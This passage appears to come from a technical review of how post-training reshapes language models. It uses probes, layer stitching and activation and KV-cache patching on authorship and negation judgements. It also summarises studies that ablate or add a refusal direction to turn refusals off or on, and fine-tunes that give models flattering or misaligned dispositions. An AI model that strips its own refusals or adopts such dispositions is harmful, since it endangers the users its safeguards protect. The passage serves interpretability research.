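The function *z* converts a probability into a position on the standard normal curve, so that *z*(0.5) is 0. An AUROC of 0.62 gives a *d′* of 0.43, and an AUROC of 0.36 gives −0.51. If the scores in both classes are normally distributed with equal variance, *d′* equals the effect size *d*. A negative value means the scores tend to rank the classes in the wrong order. A bias towards one answer can't cause this, because it shifts all scores equally.

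The effect of a patch is the share of the difference between the two checkpoints that it transfers:

$$\text{share} = \frac{d'_{\text{patched}} - d'_{\text{recipient}}}{d'_{\text{donor}} - d'_{\text{recipient}}}$$

In one of Laubrock's experiments, OLMo 2 7B judged whether negated statements were true. The base model had a *d′* of 0.34 and the SFT model 3.09. Replacing the base model's activations at the statement's tokens after layer 12 with the SFT model's raised its *d′* to 2.59, closing 82% of the gap between the two models.

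Shares from different positions don't have to add up to 100%, and a hybrid whose *d′* is outside the range of the two checkpoints has a share below 0% or above 100%. The measure is unreliable when the checkpoints barely differ. If their *d′* values are 0.38 apart, an error of 0.1 in the patched model's *d′* changes the share by 26 percentage points.

### Checking that a hybrid works

A hybrid may answer badly simply because its parts don't fit together. Laubrock used several checks:

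- **Common ancestry.** Both checkpoints must come from the same pretrained weights and arrange texts similarly. At the text positions, CKA between base and post-trained checkpoints was 0.97 to 0.999 in OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and Apertus 1.5, an open model from Project Apertus. With only 238 texts and about 4,000 dimensions, however, CKA tends to come out too high.
- **Fluency.** The hybrid should still predict ordinary text well. Perplexity stayed between 6.0 and 6.7 in Apertus hybrids and between 8.2 and 9.4 in OLMo 2 hybrids.
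- **Extreme cases.** A hybrid with none or all of its layers from the other checkpoint should match the corresponding parent. In 15 of 16 cases, *d′* was within 0.05 of the parent's.
- **A control task.** On a judgement that training hardly changed, hybrids should score about the same as their parents.

It also helps to record how much probability the hybrid gives to the permitted answers. If it gives most of its probability to other outputs, it may still rank the texts, but the ranking is less informative.

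### Authorship answers get worse at SFT

Laubrock asked the six base models and their post-trained versions, in German, whether a human or an AI had written each of 300 chat messages, 103 newspaper segments and 238 textbook summaries. The score was the log-probability of "KI" (AI) minus that of "Mensch" (human), averaged over both orders of the options.

Probes decoded authorship well in all three collections, with a median *d′* of 2.66 for the newspaper segments and 3.70 for the textbook summaries. Classifiers based on word frequencies did at least as well. The answers had *d′* values mostly near zero, and many were negative. After post-training, Qwen3 8B scored −1.01 on the newspaper segments, so it tended to rate human texts as more AI-like than AI texts.

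With the same plain prompt, the final model's answers had a lower *d′* than the base model's in 14 of 18 comparisons. The mean change across the six model families was −0.34, with a 95% interval from −0.56 to −0.11. On the textbook summaries, the fall in OLMo 2 and Apertus came at SFT:

| Checkpoint | OLMo 2 7B | Apertus 1.5 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Base | −0.12 | +0.43 |
| SFT | −0.50 | −0.04 |
| Reinforcement learning | – | 0.00 |
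| DPO | −0.46 | −0.03 |
| Final | −0.44 | −0.04 |

Not every case followed this pattern. On the chat messages, OLMo 3 Instruct changed little at SFT (from −0.05 to −0.09) but fell to −0.30 after DPO. OLMo 2 improved at SFT, from −0.07 to +0.38.

The results also depend on the prompt's wording. Laubrock tried three prompts, and only eight of the 18 comparisons showed a fall with all three. For OLMo 2 on the textbook summaries, the main case in the experiments below, paraphrasing the prompt changed a fall of 0.32 between the base and final models to a rise of 0.18. The average decline is fairly well supported, but the layers found for OLMo 2 may apply only to one prompt wording.

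Post-training also changed how the models used a stated base rate. When the prompt said that 80% of the texts came from an AI instead of 20%, an ideal judge would raise the log-odds of "AI" by 2.77 for every text. The base models raised them by 0.18 to 1.40 on average, and five of the six final models raised them by 3.67 to 10.93. Part of this increase occurred because the log-odds were generally more extreme after post-training.

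### Probe transfer at the text and at the answer

If training changed only the readout, a probe trained on the base model should still work at the text positions. It did in Laubrock's data, where the average transfer deficit at those positions was at most 0.15 at every depth. At the last prompt position, where the model forms its answer, the deficit grew with depth and averaged 0.7 to 1.9 in the upper third of the network.

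The result for the text positions is weaker than it looks because the probes already scored at their maximum in 89% of the measurements on the textbook summaries, so a moderate change in the activations would not have lowered their scores. The chat messages are a better test because such a change could have lowered the scores there. The largest deficit on the chat messages was 0.16.

Some information also became harder to decode at the last position. In four of the six families, even new probes trained on the final model did worse on at least one collection than probes trained on the base model. The largest drop was 0.90, for Gemma 3 4B on the textbook summaries. Post-training therefore changed what those models represent at the answer position, although the text positions changed little.

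### Stitching by depth

Laubrock stitched together layers from the base and SFT checkpoints of OLMo 2 and Apertus, which both have 32 layers, and tested the stitched models on the textbook summaries. The result depended on the lower layers rather than the upper ones, so SFT had changed more than the last steps before the answer.

| Lower layers | Upper layers | *d′* |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus base | Apertus base | +0.43 |
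| Apertus SFT | Apertus SFT | −0.04 |
| First 8 from Apertus base | Apertus SFT | +0.59 |
| First 8 from Apertus SFT | Apertus base | −0.50 |
| OLMo 2 base | OLMo 2 base | −0.12 |
| OLMo 2 SFT | OLMo 2 SFT | −0.50 |
| First 16 from OLMo 2 base | OLMo 2 SFT | −0.01 |
| First 6 from OLMo 2 SFT | OLMo 2 base | −0.48 |

Swapping in finer steps showed that the change built up over layers 3 to 8 in Apertus and 1 to 14 in OLMo 2. Both attention and feed-forward networks contributed. After SFT, activations usually drift most in later layers than these, but that drift can build up from changes in earlier layers.

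But some hybrids did not score between the two models they were made from. The Apertus hybrid with its bottom eight layers from the SFT model scored far below the SFT model, and it assigned 39% of its probability to the two answer words, compared with 68% for the base model and 83% for the SFT model. Replacing only the base model's first layer with the SFT model's raised *d′* from 0.43 to 0.73, although the complete SFT model scored −0.04. Swapping one layer can therefore shift *d′* by 0.30 in the opposite direction to full SFT, which lowers it by only 0.47.

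Laubrock ran the control task on statements about diverse facts, which the base and SFT models judged about equally well. No hybrid's *d′* lay more than 0.08 outside its parents' range, which shows that stitching doesn't generally damage these models. But the control is lenient because those judgements were far from chance, while the models had only weak preferences among the textbook summaries, so a small disturbance could easily change how they ranked them.

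On the chat messages, replacing the SFT model's early layers with base layers again removed most or all of the effect of SFT. Putting the first eight SFT layers into the base model did not produce the effect for either model, but putting in the first 16 did. The early weights clearly matter, but the range of layers needed depends on the texts and on the direction of the swap.

### Patching by layer and position

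Patching can show where in the prompt the difference lies. Laubrock's prompt first named the two alternatives, then gave the text, and then asked the question and ended with "Antwort:" ("Answer:"). Patching after layer 16 gave these results on the textbook summaries:

| Recipient and donor | No patch | Question and answer cue patched | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus SFT, from base | −0.04 | +0.41 | 96% |
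| Apertus base, from SFT | +0.43 | −0.42 | 181% |
| OLMo 2 SFT, from base | −0.50 | +0.04 | 142% |
| OLMo 2 base, from SFT | −0.12 | −0.61 | 129% |

Patching the text's own tokens at this layer had no clear effect. The Apertus base model still scored +0.43 with the SFT model's activations on those tokens.

This doesn't prove that SFT left the representation of the text unchanged, because information from an altered encoding of the text may already have reached the question positions by layer 16. Patching the text at lower layers is more informative.

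Laubrock therefore repeated the swap at 12 layers between 2 and 32. In OLMo 2, the text activations transferred nothing at any layer. In Apertus, the SFT model's text activations transferred 22% to 46% of the difference at layers 2 to 12. In the other direction, the base model's text activations transferred 30% to 64% at layers 4 to 12. Neither set had any effect from layer 14 onwards. So part of the change in Apertus began in the text activations.

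Below layer 12 in OLMo 2, swapping activations at the instruction before the text transferred between a third and a half of the difference, about as much as swapping them at the positions after the text. From layer 12 onwards, the positions after the text carried the difference. The instruction mentions humans and AI, so SFT may have changed how the model prepares for the judgement before it reads the text.

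Laubrock concludes that the question tokens carried little of the difference and the answer cue carried most of it. The example from the chat messages is less clear, because swapping in the SFT model's activations at the question tokens moved the Apertus base model from −0.23 to −0.46, nearly half the way to the SFT model's −0.73.

When Laubrock put the question before the text, patching the text activations at layer 16 transferred only 3% to 22% of the difference. Patching the answer cue after the text transferred all of it in one case and 42% to 49% in the other three. The effects of patching each group of positions did not sum to the effect of patching them all together. A search for one responsible position could therefore miss part of the change, just as a single-layer search can miss a task that needs two layers.

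Nobody outside the project can repeat the authorship experiments on the same texts. The newspaper articles are confidential, the textbook summaries are under copyright, and the students who wrote the chat messages have not yet been asked to consent to publication. The layer results come from only two models.

### Negated statements improve instead

Laubrock's second case uses public data and has the opposite result. The models judged sentences such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." There were 748 pairs of statements, one true and one false in each, and the highest possible *d′* was 4.54.

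| Model | Probe on base | Base answers | SFT answers | Final answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 4.54 | 0.80 | 3.36 | 3.10 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 4.54 | −0.88 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 4.54 | 4.54 | 3.77 | 3.80 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4.54 | 0.06 | – | 3.46 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.54 | 1.97 | – | 4.54 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 | – | 4.54 |

Probes decoded the truth perfectly in every base model, but four base models answered poorly, and post-training repaired their answers. Laubrock interprets this as post-training repairing the readout. The Gemma base models are weaker evidence because they assigned less than a third of their probability to "True" and "False".

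A probe can score perfectly on the negated statements even if the model doesn't represent whether they are true. Every statement in the set contains "not", so a statement is true exactly when the city and country don't match. A probe trained only on these statements can learn to detect the mismatch and ignore the negation. When Laubrock trained probes on the positive versions ("The city of Bokaro is in India.") and applied them to the negated ones, the probes tended to score false statements as truer than true ones in both the OLMo 2 and the Apertus base model, with *d′* values of −1.28 and −1.43. After SFT, the same test gave +0.69 and +3.05. SFT may therefore have improved how the models combine a fact with a negation, as well as how they read out the result. A probe trained on positive and negated statements together would be a better test.

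Stitching together layers from the Apertus base and SFT models showed that the repair was mainly in layers 9 to 16. When the first eight layers came from the base model and the rest from the SFT model, the answers stayed at the maximum. When the first 16 came from the base model, *d′* fell to −0.94, slightly below the base model's score.

Patching across layers showed how the repair moved through OLMo 2's grid of activations. These are the shares transferred from the SFT model to the base model, measured on 100 pairs:

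| Patched positions | Layer 10 | Layer 12 | Layer 14 | Layer 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement | 22% | 82% | 67% | 33% |
| After the statement | 36% | 37% | 52% | 97% |

When the SFT model's activations for the statement replaced the base model's at layer 12, most of the base model's wrong answers were corrected. The base model's later layers could therefore process the statement correctly once its activations had changed. By layer 16, most of the relevant information had reached the positions after the statement, and from layer 20 most of it was at the final position.

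This prompt put the question before the statement, so the question might have affected how the model processed the statement. But the result was similar when the statement came first, with a share of 75% at layer 12. In OLMo 2, SFT changed the representation of a negated statement, not only its readout.

The other models relied less on the statement. Its activations transferred at most 23% of the repair in Apertus, 19% in Gemma 3 4B and 45% in Gemma 3 12B. In Apertus, the positions after the statement already carried 96% at layer 10. In Gemma 3 12B, the instruction and question before the statement carried 90% at layer 16, a third of the way up the network. In all four models, the positions after the statement carried the repair from about the middle of the network onwards, but it reached them by different routes.

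### Changing the training data

SFT may have helped with negation and harmed authorship judgements because its data contained examples of only the first. Laubrock searched OLMo 2's SFT data and found 2,685 requests to judge statements as true or false but none to judge who wrote a text. A keyword search can miss examples, so Laubrock also ran a training experiment.

Every version started from the OLMo 2 7B base model and was trained with LoRA on the same 20,000 conversations. Some versions were also trained on 1,994 authorship judgements about German news articles, with correct labels, random labels, or labels that called the more formal texts AI-written. The table gives the mean *d′* of the answers over three training runs.

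| Test texts | No judgements | Correct labels | Formality labels | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News like the training texts | −0.30 | 4.28 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Newspaper segments | −0.06 | 2.18 | −0.35 | −0.06 |
| Textbook summaries | −0.12 | 1.39 | 0.32 | 0.03 |
| Chat messages | 0.04 | −0.58 | −0.29 | −0.21 |

Training on correct labels greatly improved the answers on three of the four sets but pushed those on the chat messages below chance. Training on an unrelated yes-or-no judgement about each text's topic had little effect on the three original sets, so practice with short judgements doesn't explain the improvement.

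Laubrock then tested why the chat answers went wrong. A probe trained on news in the base model also ranked the chat messages in the wrong order (*d′* of −0.44). Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.68 with the answers of the models trained on correct labels, but only 0.04 with those of the models trained on random labels. The 0.68 correlation fell only to 0.63 after controlling for a classifier based on word frequencies. The fine-tuned models seem to have learned to use information about news authorship that the base model already represented, and to apply it to chat messages, where it produces wrong answers.

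Probes trained on the base model still worked at the text positions after this fine-tuning, with almost no deficit. At the last position of the newspaper prompts, the deficit in the upper third of the network was 2.09 with correct labels and 0.86 with random ones. Training on random labels therefore changed the activations at the answer position considerably without giving the model a useful readout, which is another reason not to treat a large change in activations as evidence of a change in ability.

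This is the best evidence that training data can set the direction of a readout. It doesn't explain why Ai2's SFT made authorship answers worse. The version without added judgements was trained on only about 2% of the original conversations and did not reproduce that decline.

### Facts, truth and refusal

Laubrock's two judgements behaved differently, so other concepts may also differ in whether they keep their location or direction. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B.

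To find where the models use facts, the first experiments patched activations within each model, from a true statement such as "The city of Paris is in France." into a false one that differed only in its subject, such as "The city of Seattle is in France." Measuring how patching each layer and token position affected the answer "TRUE" gave a map for each checkpoint.

In the Llama models, the maps of the base and post-trained checkpoints correlated at 0.98 or more on all seven sets of statements. The largest effects were at the subject, the object and the last token. The high correlations are direct evidence that the places where changing a fact changes the answer stayed nearly the same, both after SFT and in the Instruct model. However, Du and colleagues set every effect in the lower half of the range to zero and rounded the rest to ten levels, so smaller effects could have moved without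 changing the maps. Even with this rounding, some individual cells differed by half of the full scale.

They also patched the same facts between checkpoints. Base activations almost always worked in the post-trained models, but activations from the post-trained models often failed in the base model. Apparently, the upper layers of a post-trained model can still use the base model's representation, but the base model cannot use some of what post-training added. This is not a general rule, because in Laubrock's results for negation in OLMo 2, the base model's upper layers could use the SFT model's activations.

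For truthfulness, Du and colleagues computed mean-difference directions between true and false statements at one layer of the base and Instruct models. On the Instruct model's activations, the base model's direction had a classification accuracy between 2.3 points lower and 3.8 points higher than the Instruct model's own direction, and it steered the answers about equally well. The direction therefore persisted through training and still affected answers at that layer, but testing one layer can't show whether the concept became usable earlier or later in the network.

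The result for refusal was different. They reduced refusals by removing a direction at all layers, and caused refusals by adding that direction at the layer where they had found it. The table gives the percentage of requests that the Llama models refused.

| Direction used | Instruct, harmful | Instruct, harmless | SFT, harmful | SFT, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 0% | 99% | 1% |
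| From the same model | 1% | 100% | 79% | 100% |
| From the base model | 95% | 8% | 99% | 85% |

The base model's refusal direction had almost no effect on the Instruct model and differed greatly from those of the post-trained models. Du and colleagues conclude that post-training changes the refusal direction and that the base model's version transfers poorly.

The SFT results are less clear than this summary suggests. Adding the base direction made the SFT model refuse 85% of harmless requests, so the direction transferred fairly well in that test. It didn't stop the model from refusing harmful requests, but this is weak evidence against transfer, because even the SFT model's own direction only reduced those refusals from 99% to 79%.

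The base model refused only 21% of the harmful requests, so its direction, the difference between its activations for harmful and harmless prompts, may mostly reflect harmfulness rather than refusal. Zhao and colleagues found separate directions for these two concepts in chat models. The comparison may therefore involve both, and the low similarity need not mean that training rotated the direction for either one. Du and colleagues also chose the most effective layer and token position for each model, and directions from different layers can differ even within one checkpoint.

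The differences between the SFT checkpoint here and the Instruct model also can't show what later training stages add to SFT, because the two were trained separately. Ai2 trained the SFT checkpoint from the Llama base model, and Meta trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

### Copying preferences from the middle layers

Chaudhury (2025), in *Alignment is Localized*, makes a stronger claim about layers, that the effect of preference training sits in the middle of the network. Chaudhury copied activations from Llama 3.2 1B Instruct into its base model, one layer at a time, and used 80 pairs of preferred and rejected answers to measure:

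$$\Delta \log p = \log p(y^{+} \mid x) - \log p(y^{-} \mid x)$$

Here *y⁺* is the preferred answer. The gap grew most after patches in the middle layers, especially around layer 8 of 16, and hardly changed after patches in early or late layers. Patching in the opposite direction or with random noise had little effect.

The late-layer result is hard to reconcile with the method. If a patch near the top replaces the activations at every position, the base model contributes only its last few layers. The output should then be close to the Instruct model's, and the gap should change by nearly the whole difference between the two models. A late patch could have little effect if it covered only some positions or if the two models had similar gaps to begin with, but then the result would not show that preferences are in the middle layers.

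A LASSO regression that predicted the patching effect from the distance between the two models' activations also selected only layer 8. But the coefficient was negative (−0.18), so a larger distance at that layer went with a smaller gain. LASSO sets most coefficients to zero and tends to keep only one of several similar predictors. Distances at neighbouring layers are usually similar, so the selection of layer 8 alone is weak evidence that the other layers don't matter.

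Chaudhury also reports that four components of the activations reproduced nearly the whole effect. According to the text, these components account for about 15% of the variance, but the table lists a variance ratio of 0.986. If the higher figure is right, the patch copied almost the entire activation, so its success is little evidence of a small preference subspace.

The experiment also does not isolate the effect of DPO. The figure labels the tuned model as DPO, but the text says it came from supervised fine-tuning. Given these inconsistencies and the use of only one pair of models, Chaudhury's claim about middle layers is a hypothesis, and the experiment needs to be repeated on an SFT checkpoint and the DPO model trained from it.

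### Template tokens and cached activations

Laubrock's prompts had no chat template, so an ordinary question filled the positions after the text. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, found that template tokens are crucial in chat models. They also cite Leong and colleagues (2025), who found that refusal relies on information the model gathers at these tokens. This fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that refusals fell when they deleted those tokens.

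Loos and Eberle (2026), in *KV-Cache Patching*, tested the role of earlier tokens by swapping the cached vectors that later tokens attend to. At every layer, attention computes a key vector and a value vector for each position, and the model caches them so that it doesn't have to process the whole prompt again for each new token. When a base model generates an answer from a fine-tuned model's cache, it attends to the prompt as the fine-tuned model processed it, but generates the answer with its own weights.

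Loos and Eberle fine-tuned three models of up to 8 billion parameters on 12 narrow tasks with LoRA. Their "base" models were already instruction-tuned, so the experiments concern further fine-tuning. The cache they swapped between checkpoints covered the prompt without its last token, the whole prompt, or the prompt and the answer so far.

The outcome depended on what the model had learned:

- Conventions, such as always answering in German or refusing every request, mostly transferred with the cache.
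- Dispositions, such as flattery or the harmful attitudes that a model can pick up from bad medical advice, also transferred to a substantial degree. In Qwen2.5 7B, the medical fine-tune gave misaligned answers 7.2% of the time and its starting model never did. With the cache for both prompt and answer, the starting model reached 4.8%.
- Abilities, such as extracting records or converting spelling to pronunciation, mostly did not transfer.

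The reverse swap removed most of the conventions and dispositions from the fine-tuned models but affected the abilities less. So for conventions and dispositions, much of the change from fine-tuning was in how the models processed the prompt, while the abilities depended more on using the fine-tuned weights to generate the answer.

When Loos and Eberle extended the swap one token at a time, the starting model's predictions jumped towards the fine-tuned model's at a few positions, mainly in the system prompt (the standing instructions before the user's request) and the chat template. For dispositions, the last prompt token caused another large shift. These tokens were the same in every training example, which may be why the fine-tuned models store general behaviour there.

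The swap replaces all layers of the cache at once, so it can show which positions matter to the behaviour but not which layers. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), cited by Loos and Eberle, patched a starting model's prompt activations into a misaligned fine-tune and found that misalignment fell most when they patched earlier layers.

Fine-tuned models relied less on their own cache when trained with higher learning rates or with full fine-tuning instead of LoRA, and some conventions persisted after the swap. SFT and DPO on all of a model's weights may therefore spread a behaviour more widely than these small adapters did.
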